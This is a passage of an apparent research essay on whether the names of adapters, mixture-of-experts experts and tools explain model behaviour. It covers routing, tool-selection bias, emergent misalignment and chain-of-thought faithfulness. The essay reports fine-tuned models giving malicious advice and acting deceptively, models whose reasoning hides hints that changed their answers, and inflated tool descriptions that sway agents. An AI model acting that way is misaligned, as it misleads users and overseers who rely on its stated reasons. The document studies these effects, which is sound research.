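| Restricted count, pretraining, and words without context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate network had the least faithful modules. Its count module had access to the image features, so it could learn to find objects itself. In one example it returned the correct count of three although the find module had output meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes. The researchers improved faithfulness by restricting count's inputs, pretraining find and filter on labelled examples of their own tasks, and hiding the rest of the sentence from each module. Together these changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and produced a faithfulness score of 0.47, still only about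 half the maximum.

Accuracy and faithfulness don't always conflict. In similar tests on questions about written passages, extra training on the correct intermediate outputs made the modules more faithful and raised performance slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. How well a module's name matched what it did also depended on the input. The find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, and 0.05 for safety pins.

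### Two adapters with separate skills

Developers often train adapters separately, which prevents one adapter from taking over another's job during training. Ge tested how well this separates their skills by inventing two computer languages that the base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, could not already know. Fauxjson is the data format JSON with its symbols swapped. For example, if `{` becomes `}`, `}` becomes `:` and `:` becomes `{`, then `{"a": 1}` becomes `}"a"{ 1:`. Fauxthon does the same to the keywords and symbols of the programming language Python. One adapter trained on 20,000 translations into Fauxjson, and the other trained on 20,000 programming exercises in Fauxthon.

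| Test | Base model | Fauxjson adapter | Fauxthon adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations into Fauxjson (of 50) | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Fauxthon program tests (of 500) | 0 | 0 | 290 |

Each adapter raised the score on the task in its name, and neither helped with the other task. This supports the names much better than a gain on one task alone, because it rules out the possibility that either adapter would have produced the gain. By contrast, the medical and finance adapters of Adaptive Minds did equally well on medical exam questions. Real subjects will rarely give results as clean as Ge's, since a base model already contains a good deal of medical and financial knowledge.

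Ge then gave the model longer tasks, in which it had to convert a data file and write a program to process it. A hand-written rule switched adapters according to the extension of the file that the model was writing. On tasks that called for Fauxjson and ordinary Python, the model passed 18 of 50 with this rule and 37 when it selected the adapters itself. Ge attributes the improvement to the model's unexpected use of the Fauxjson adapter to write the Python program.

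An adapter named after a data format therefore seems to have helped with programming, although its training data contained only translations. Ge doesn't explain why. The difference between 18 and 37 is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks, but it comes from a single training run with one attempt per task. With the Fauxjson adapter attached throughout, the model passed none of the 50 tasks, so if the adapter did help with the Python, it must have hurt performance at some other step. Swapping adapters only while the model writes the program would show whether the adapter caused the gain.

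An adapter's name also leaves out what the adapter damages. The Fauxthon adapter adds Fauxthon but removes most of the model's ability to write ordinary Python. With the adapter attached throughout, the model passed only 7.3% of HumanEval+, a Python programming test, far below the base model's score.

Even the clean separation in the table depended on the test. In the longer tasks that combined ordinary JSON with Fauxthon, the base model passed 22 of 50 with no adapter, twice as many as with the Fauxthon adapter always on. These tasks allowed up to 20 turns, which perhaps let the model work out the language by trial and error. Without the adapter, the base model couldn't use Fauxthon in a single reply, but it sometimes could when given more turns.

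### How a mixture of experts selects its experts

Most research on what modules specialize in concerns mixtures of experts. These experts acquire any specialization during training, without being assigned a subject, and researchers try to name it afterwards.

At each layer, the router computes

g = Ph

Here h is the token's hidden state, the vector that represents it at that layer, and P is a matrix with one row for each expert. The product g contains one score per expert. As with the adapters in *MoLoRA*, the router keeps the k highest scorers, and the layer adds up what they compute, with weights s based on the scores:

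Σ sₑEₑ(h)

In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, there are 24 such layers with 32 experts each, and k is 4.

Since the router only multiplies h by a fixed matrix, tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores. In symbols, for two tokens,

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most by which P can stretch a vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a tighter version of this bound and find the predicted pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold. P reduces a hidden state of several thousand numbers to a few dozen scores, so tokens with very different hidden states can go to the same experts.

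They conclude that experts specialize according to how the model arranges its hidden states, which needn't match how people would sort text by subject. To test whether the two match, they took 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with solutions written by 60 reasoning models, and measured which experts these solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most frequently selected experts that together accounted for 80% of the selections. They then compared two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one.

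Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts. That was about the same as the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and far less than the overlap between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. An expert that looks like a "geometry expert" in one model's solutions may therefore be much less active when another model solves the same geometry problem.

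The text a model reads can also be a poor predictor of which experts it will use. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts. The activation patterns diverged only once the model began generating an answer to the exam question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that late layers already represent the output, and that this model begins its reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt.

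### What the experts specialize in

Some experts are used heavily for nearly every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, into nine domains and recorded the routing in three models. A group of two to five experts per layer, which they call a "standing committee", received a large share of the routing weight in nearly every domain. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the weight. Someone who recorded only the legal questions would see these experts used each time and might well name them legal experts, even though biology questions would also be routed to them.

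The committee also affects the output. When the researchers blocked it in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other, equally busy experts. The committee's size may also be partly a result of the test, because by default the researchers recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions on different subjects can end in much the same way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick likewise suggest that the shared experts may reflect a sentence structure common to the test questions.

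An expert may also handle several unrelated topics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. For each expert they picked the 20 features that best predicted its selection, and they sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one coherent subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. Features assigned at random would fall into

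50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for the smaller model OLMoE. The experts are thus more coherent than chance would make them, but closer to a random collection than to a single subject. One responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

Lasy and colleagues offer an explanation for these odd combinations. Text about spices rarely contains C++ code, so one expert can handle both with little risk of confusing them, whereas two closely related topics would often interfere. Training adds to the effect because developers usually penalize uneven use of the experts. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject's tokens across many experts to avoid the penalty.

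The researchers then tested whether people could describe such experts at all. One language model wrote a description of each expert from examples grouped by feature, and another used the description to predict which new passages would activate the expert. These descriptions scored an F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the tokens that most often went to the expert. Always predicting "active" would have scored 0.26. Long descriptions that list many topics are better than word lists, but they still lead to many wrong predictions, and a one-word name would leave out most of the topics.

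### The case for meaningful names

Other researchers have found experts that are easier to name. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model label experts in three models. Another model then used the labels to recognize text that activated each expert, and most labels scored above 0.8. They argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX typesetting code, and that few cover a broad domain. Some did match a domain, including one in OLMoE that worked mostly on legal and patent documents and raised the probability of words such as "patents" and "inventor".

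They also checked whether the labelled experts affected the output. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences in which the label implied the expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. In sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it 80% of the time.

The labels' high scores depend partly on the test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of matching and non-matching examples, and took the matching ones from text that activated the expert most strongly. Always answering "match" would score 0.67 on this test. When Lasy and colleagues ran the same labelling method in their own stricter test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. I think the two results are compatible, because a label can describe the text an expert responds to most strongly and still miss much of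 what the router sends it. The stricter test is more relevant to a user who sees a name beside an ordinary request.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, also report that a minority of experts in three models had clear domain preferences. Multiplying the router's scores for these experts by a factor such as 1.2 improved accuracy by about 2% on average. Lowering the scores reduced accuracy, in one model from 60.8% to 55.6% on an emotion-recognition test. So these experts contribute to the tasks for which the router prefers them, but as Lasy and colleagues point out about similar findings, that doesn't make the task an expert's only role. An expert that is often active on Spanish text may still be used mostly for other things.

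### Informative routing need not be an explanation

Routing records can contain enough information to reconstruct most of a text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to recover text using only the list of experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. Given the selections from all 24 layers, the network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly in 32-token passages. They advise operators to protect routing records as carefully as the text.

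This is less surprising given how much information the selections can carry. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so one layer's selection can carry up to 15.1 bits, and 24 layers up to 363. Correlations between layers make the real figure much lower, but identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. Naming one adapter from a library of 30 gives at most 4.9 bits about an entire request.

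Reconstructing the input from a record of the routing shows that the selections depend on the text in a regular way. It doesn't show what any expert computed, or whether the next token would have been different without that expert, so the record doesn't explain the output. An operator who already has the prompt learns little about the model's behavior by recovering it from the routing.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics indicate which experts matter. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as how often the router uses them. They removed the top-ranked expert, measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, and repeated this with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic indicated importance, removing the top-ranked expert should do more harm. It did not reliably do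 more harm for any of the four statistics, in any of the five layers tested in each of three models. With 200 positions per test, the study could have missed a small effect.

In the early and middle layers, hardly any expert was essential. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, and removing seven of them in one of these layers lowered the probability of the correct next token by roughly 8% on average. In the last layer, the same removal lowered it by about 35%. Blocking a standing committee did much more damage, but the results are compatible. Engmann and colleagues removed experts at one position at a time, while the committee experiment blocked a group of experts for every token, so errors could build up over a whole answer.

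Selecting an expert, like selecting an adapter, doesn't guarantee that it contributes. Herbst and colleagues note that an expert can receive a token and output a vector close to zero, so they ranked text by the length of the vector the expert added.

### What carries over to separately trained adapters

Several of these findings depend on how mixtures of experts are trained. Developers train the experts together, often with a penalty for uneven use, and this pushes unrelated topics into one expert. Joint training doesn't affect an adapter trained alone on medical questions, so there is little reason to expect that adapter to also handle spices and C++. If its developers named it honestly, the name at least describes its training data correctly, whereas an expert's name is a guess someone makes after training.

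Adapters don't necessarily form a standing committee either. The closest counterpart is the base model, which probably supplies most of the grammar and general reasoning whichever adapter the software loads. The router equation doesn't describe Adaptive Minds, but it comes closer to describing systems that score adapters for each token, such as *MoLoRA*. The results on experts are more relevant to developers who train adapters jointly with a router, unless they also train the modules to differ.

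Like a module in a neural module network, an adapter learns whatever improves its training score, which may not be the skill it is named for. The legal adapter in Adaptive Minds, for example, seems to have learned mostly an answer format. The base model can also do the work that a user attributes to the adapter, just as a flexible count module could do the find module's job.

Developers of adapter systems can also test names the way these researchers do. Ge's comparison, in which each adapter attempts both tasks, needs no access to the model's internals. The disagreement over expert labels suggests including ordinary requests among the examples as well as those that suit the adapter best. The removal experiments give developers reason not to treat how often an adapter runs as a measure of how much it matters.

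### Narrow training with broad effects

An adapter can do what its name suggests and also change the model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly far outside it. In the original experiments, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational. An adapter trained on any of these datasets could reasonably be named "code".

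Small adapters are enough to produce the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite experiments that produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which has 8,192 trained numbers for a matrix with 4096 rows and columns. They themselves fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, using rank-32 adapters, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, so a model that had learned to give bad medical advice didn't count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

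For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control adapter on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. If such a pair were trained on medical questions, a developer could name both adapters "medical", though only the one trained on bad answers would be likely to cause trouble when a user asked about something else. A label that also gave the adapter's overall rate of misalignment would still be incomplete, because models with nearly the same rate differed in which kinds of bad behavior had increased. These comparisons rest on one training run for each model and dataset.

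The effect of harmful fine-tuning doesn't spread evenly across prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the center of the training data in the base model's hidden states. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from requests for advice to code, shrank the effect by about half on average. An adapter trained on harmful medical advice may therefore affect a request for financial advice more than a request for a program, and a reader couldn't tell this from the name "medical".

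Researchers disagree about how much these models have in common internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, by their connection with misalignment, and found that three of the top five locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues compared the directions in which misalignment shifts the hidden states. The directions were similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code, at −0.04. Both findings could be correct, because the same heads can output different vectors. But one internal check may not be enough to screen a library of adapters. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its misalignment worse.

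Most of these experiments used deliberately harmful data, and the controls suggest that an adapter trained on sound medical answers would normally be safe. The exceptions are harder to anticipate. Domingues and colleagues cite reports of emergent misalignment from data that looks harmless, such as statements of unusual aesthetic preferences.

Routing by subject would limit the damage from a bad adapter, because a medical adapter would receive mostly medical requests. It could also hide the problem from developers who check each adapter only on its own subject. But a user may ask about a diagnosis, how to pay for the treatment, and what to tell an employer, all in the same message. A system that selects one adapter per request would then use the medical adapter for all three answers.

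## What drives the choice of module?

A router picks an adapter without running it. When the base model does the routing, any part of its prompt can affect the choice, and so can its training. The displayed name identifies the chosen adapter but doesn't explain why it was chosen. To find a cause, someone has to change one thing, such as a word in the request or the order of the domains in the prompt, and see whether the router picks a different adapter.

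### How often Adaptive Minds picks the matching adapter

The designers tested the first version on 25 questions, and the base model chose the intended domain every time. With so few questions, a router that is wrong 11% of the time would still get them all right about once in 20 attempts. On a similar set of questions, a program that counted keywords chose correctly 48.3% of the time. It found no keywords in "What causes a common cold?", and it could mistake "high blood pressure" for small talk because "high" contains "hi". The designers concluded that the base model routes by meaning and doesn't need keywords.

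The later version of *Adaptive Minds* reports more mixed results. The router scored 98.3% on 60 requests that the designers wrote, but these contained obvious cues, such as the word "regex" in requests for regular expressions. The designers then tested it on requests from existing test sets, using 100 for each kind of task.

| Requests | Sent to the matching adapter |
|---|---|
| Designers' own set | 98.3% |
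| Bash commands | 97% |
| Sequence diagrams in the Mermaid format | 96% |
| Regular expressions | 94% |
| Removal of personal data | 93% |
| Plain-English questions for SPARQL | 23% |
| Neutral function-calling requests | 1% |

SPARQL is a language for querying databases of linked facts, and function calling means writing a structured request to another program. One of the SPARQL questions was "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?", and an example of a function-calling request is "Find me a flight from SFO to JFK." Neither specifies the form of the answer.

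To explain the pattern, the designers counted how many requests contained at least one of the matching adapter's trigger keywords. At least 85% did in the four test sets with high scores, but none did in the SPARQL and function-calling sets. The designers suggest that operators make this count on their own users' requests before deployment to predict whether the router will be good enough. The count takes almost no effort and would have predicted both failures.

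The count is weaker evidence about causes. The test sets differ in many ways besides keywords, and a request containing "redact" also states the job more clearly. Keywords can't be the whole explanation, because 23 SPARQL questions without any keywords still reached the right adapter. A better test would be to add "Answer with a SPARQL query" to the same 100 questions, or replace "redact" with "black out", and measure how much the routing changes.

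The results of the two versions may also be compatible. A question about the common cold is about medicine even if it contains no medical keyword. But the SPARQL adapter is named for the form of its output, not for a topic, so a router could understand a question about a painter's student perfectly and still fail to pick that adapter.

The designers' own defense is similar. When a request has no sign of a specialist task, the router mostly uses the base model, which they consider consistent with reserving specialists for requests that explicitly call for them. This is sensible for a user who wants the student's name. But the SPARQL test scores the query, and the base model scored zero on it without the adapter, so an application built to query a database would lose everything the adapter adds. The designers also acknowledge that the router sent some requests to a wrong specialist with a similar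 kind of output, which their defense doesn't cover.

Another table in the same paper gives 95% for SPARQL routing with the deployed router, which combines a heuristic with a language-model fallback. The paper doesn't explain the difference from 23%. The two tests may have used different routers or differently worded requests, but that is a guess.

### Descriptions, input fields and list order

Adaptive Minds offers its adapters to the base model as tools, so the closest evidence on what drives its choices comes from experiments in which models choose among ordinary tools that do the same job. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect applications to outside services. A model choosing such a tool sees the server's name, the tool's name, a description, and a parameter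 schema, which lists the input fields. They built sets of two, three or five tools that differed in only one of these four. They gave five recent models 50 requests for each of five tasks, such as sending an email, and balanced the order of the tools.

They then fitted a model of the choice:

Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the field under test and 0 if it has the other, and γᵢ is the advantage of being in place i on the list. So β measures the effect of the field with position held fixed. Parameter schemas had the largest effect. With three tools, the median size of β among estimates clearly different from zero was 3.82 for parameter schemas, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4.4. Descriptions that explained the inputs also tended to raise a tool's odds, and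 tool names rarely mattered.

Some of these effects came from a single word. When two email tools differed only in whether the address field was called "to" or "recipient_id", the models chose the second tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the second tool's field was called "receiver" instead, they chose it in 35% to 51%. The researchers suspect that "recipient_id" suggests an account number rather than an email address. In a follow-up, the preference largely disappeared when both fields had the same written explanation.

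Position mattered most when little else distinguished the tools. When two tools for placing orders differed only in server name or tool name, each of the five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. An explicit requirement could override position. When the request included copying in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second.

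The same kinds of preference appear among real services. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once. To measure bias, they compared each service's share of the choices, Pᵢ, with an even split among K services:

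δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

This is the fraction of choices that would have to change to make the shares equal. With five services, it is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if the model always picks the same one. Across seven models, the average ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for particular services and from 0.17 to 0.50 for positions.

Descriptions again had a strong effect. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group shifted about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices on average. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects. Yet the seven features the researchers measured, including how closely a description matched the request, explained less than 40% of the variation in the services' popularity.

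Part of the rest may come from training. When the researchers trained a small model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with one service's details, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below an even share of 20%. The increase shows that a cause can be absent from the prompt, so keeping every routing prompt would not be enough to find it.

A description can also attract a model with claims that have nothing to do with the request. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted altered copies of real tools, each with one specific flaw. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units", whose description claimed "research-grade" power, instead of the ordinary converter. The six larger models in the study called tools with inflated claims in 21.6% of the tasks that included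 one, and tools with each of the other five kinds of flaw in less than 10%. The share of calls that went to planted tools averaged 1.0% per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A plain copy with no inflated claim would be a useful control, because a model offered two converters will sometimes pick the copy regardless of its description.

Not all of these findings carry over to adapters. Descriptions and list order have direct counterparts in Adaptive Minds, but input fields, which had the largest effect that Li and colleagues found, do not. Every adapter in Adaptive Minds takes a question as its input.

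### Two adapters with identical weights

Suppose an operator registers the same medical adapter file twice, as M1 and M2, with the same system prompt. One entry's description lists health, diseases and treatments, and the other adds "a world-class medical expert" to the same list. The router still has to pick one, but an adapter swap would show that the choice has no effect on the answer, because the weights and prompts are the same.

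To find out what drives its choice, the operator sends the same requests with the praised entry listed first and then with it listed second. In half of the runs, the operator also exchanges the names M1 and M2, so that a preference for one name cancels out. Imagine these results:

| | Praised entry first | Praised entry second |
|---|---|---|
| Router picks the praised entry | 95% | 55% |
| Router picks the plain entry | 5% | 45% |

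On average, the router picks the praised entry 75% of the time and the plain one 25%, a difference of 50 percentage points. It picks the first entry 70% of the time (the average of 95% and 45%) and the second 30%, a difference of 40 points. The adapters have the same abilities, so the description caused the first difference and the list order caused the second.

A user would see only "M1" or "M2". The name would be correct, as would a log with the file's hash, but neither would show the praise or the order. If the operator had called the entries "Medical" and "Clinical", the user might even infer a reason for the choice from the name.

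The invented numbers are not extreme. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran nearly this experiment with pairs of ordinary tools and two small OpenAI models. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's, or roughly 86% to 14%. Wang fixed the analysis in advance but calls the results provisional until independent raters have checked the wording of the praise. In an earlier, exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time, so a new model could favor either position.

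Real adapters differ in what they can do, which limits how much their descriptions and order matter. In Wang's tests, praise never led either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But it led the smaller model to pick tools with too low a numerical limit 51% of the time, up from 16%. By analogy, a model choosing among medical, chemistry and finance adapters will probably pick the medical one for a question about diabetes, whatever their order or wording. Order and wording are more likely to determine the choice when a library holds several medical adapters with similar descriptions, as the project's own collection does.

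### Whether to use a specialist at all

The choice also depends on the options that the router doesn't pick. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, studied agent skills, which are instruction files that a model can open after seeing only their names and descriptions. The researchers kept 82 tasks and their relevant skills fixed, and added irrelevant skills. With no irrelevant skills, three models opened 73.6% of the relevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, they opened 27.4%. They rarely opened a wrong skill instead, and in about half of the runs they opened none.

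When the researchers asked the models only to choose skills, without doing the task, the models still picked 73.9% of the relevant ones from the same long list. The descriptions of the irrelevant skills seem to be much of the reason the models opened so few relevant skills while doing the tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, hiding only those descriptions raised the share of relevant skills that the models opened from 18.3% to 63.3%, although this comparison used one run per task and model.

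Adaptive Minds' single-adapter mode chooses the adapter in a separate step, which resembles the easier condition. In its multi-step mode, the model that chooses is also working on the problem, so this mode may be more exposed to this failure. If an operator adds hundreds of adapters, the medical one could run less often even though nobody has changed that adapter, its description or the requests.

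A model can also fail to use a tool it needs, or call one it doesn't need. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each question ten times without tools. If a model failed a question even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models' decisions about whether to call the tool didn't match this measure of need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

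These rates mix serious errors with harmless ones. Qwen3-8B's 41.7% mismatch in arithmetic consisted mostly of calculator calls it didn't need. Llama 3.2 3B's errors were more damaging. It skipped the calculator on 39.0% of all problems, although it couldn't reliably solve them alone.

To find the source of the mismatch, the researchers trained two linear classifiers, or probes, on the model's hidden states. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether it would call it. Both were often accurate, though need was harder to predict for factual questions. In most mismatches, the first probe judged the need correctly but the model acted otherwise. The two probes also relied on nearly unrelated directions in the late layers' hidden states at the last token before the answer.

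Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. The evidence for "doing" is stronger, because pushing the hidden state along the second probe's direction reversed 66% to 100% of the mistaken decisions. The evidence for "knowing" is correlational, as they acknowledge, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. But using the first probe to force or block calls cut Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4%, so the information it found was useful for deciding when to make a call.

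Other researchers trace the decision inside the network in more detail. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that the start of a tool call depends on the wording of the request, the content of the task, the tools' definitions and the template for writing a call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines which tool a model picks, partly by replacing hidden states and checking whether the call changes. These methods can identify causes that no change to the prompt would reveal, but they require access to the model's internals.

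Cheng and colleagues also tried a much easier method. Before each model answered, they asked it whether it needed the tool. The replies were poor guides to actual need, scoring between −0.04 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One model answered "no" to every factual question. Asking also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems, compared with runs without the question.

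## Do models' stated reasons match the causes of their choices?

A system could also print a reason beside the adapter's name, such as "I chose the medical adapter because the question is about diabetes." That reason could be true and still omit what decided the choice. If two medical entries are otherwise identical, their order in the list or praise in one description can determine which one the model picks. To measure how often stated reasons leave out a cause, researchers have to know the cause, so many of them introduce one deliberately.

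### Planting a cause

The standard experiment starts with a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence attributing that option to a Stanford professor. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and check whether its explanation mentions the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

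If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the explanations for those answers mention it, the mention rate is 25%. Showing that the hint had an effect requires comparison with a run without it. That comparison isn't conclusive for a single answer, because almost any change to a prompt can change a close decision, and if the model switched for another reason, its explanation could leave out the hint and still be accurate.

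In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They biased the prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert. The bias shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote before answering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

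Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the hints switched 20% to 45% of the answers on average. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young measured them in two ways. In one, a judge model decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, any matching keyword counted as acknowledgment, and a panel of models judged only the cases with no keyword match.

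| Hint | Judge model | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an influence and then argue for its answer on other grounds. Differences in method also make it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader criterion and updates to the model may explain the gap.

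Where a cause appears also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked about two-sided issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's views. This information appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. They measured how often answers took the user's side and, when they did, how often the chain of thought stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's views.

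Every model stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. To see how often a preference went unreported, the researchers combined the two measurements:

unreported adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

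If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 60% of those come with a statement of the decision, unreported adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Unreported adoption was higher for tool output in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models followed more preferences in the user's message without reporting them.

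This experiment is weaker than Young's in one respect, because Gema and colleagues didn't confirm that the information caused each answer. They left out questions on which the model took a firm position without the information, but with only two sides to choose from, some of the remaining answers would have matched the user's views anyway. These matches affect the size of the rates more than the comparison between message and tool.

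The adapters' descriptions appear in the router's instructions, not in the user's message. Gema and colleagues didn't test such descriptions. If the pattern carries over, a router's stated reason would be more likely to mention the user's words than an adapter's flattering description.

A model can acknowledge an influence frequently and still be swayed by it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports that, in models that read both images and text, adding a misleading text cue can increase both the acknowledgement rate and the errors the cue causes. Such a model makes more mistakes, but its acknowledgements help someone checking its answers see what caused them.

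### Reasons written before and after a choice

A model generates each token from the text so far, so the order of reason and answer matters. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, r for reasoning written first and e for a reason written afterwards, the two orders are:

- Reasoning first: the model draws r from P(r | x), then y from P(y | x, r).
- Answer first: the model draws y from P(y | x), then e from P(e | x, y).

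Reasoning that a model writes before its answer becomes part of the input for that answer and can help determine it. A reason written afterwards can't have contributed to the answer, but it can still be accurate if the same features of the prompt that caused the answer also shape the explanation.

Reasoning written before an answer doesn't necessarily influence it either. Young describes an earlier test in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

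In the first version of Adaptive Minds, any stated reason for the router's choice would have to come after the choice. A developer could prompt the router to write its reason first. The reason could then influence the choice, but asking for it might also change which adapter the router picks, just as asking Qwen3-8B whether it needed a calculator changed many of its decisions to use one.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to the prompt stating that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer. Across 2,116 questions, this raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22% without the sentence. After answering, each model had to complete a sentence explaining why it had chosen the option. The explanations attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8% of items for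 three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% for the fourth.

These rates are far below the 69.7% that Young found in reasoning written before the answer. The order of reasoning and answer probably accounts for some of the difference, but the models, hints and scoring also differed, so the two studies can't show how much.

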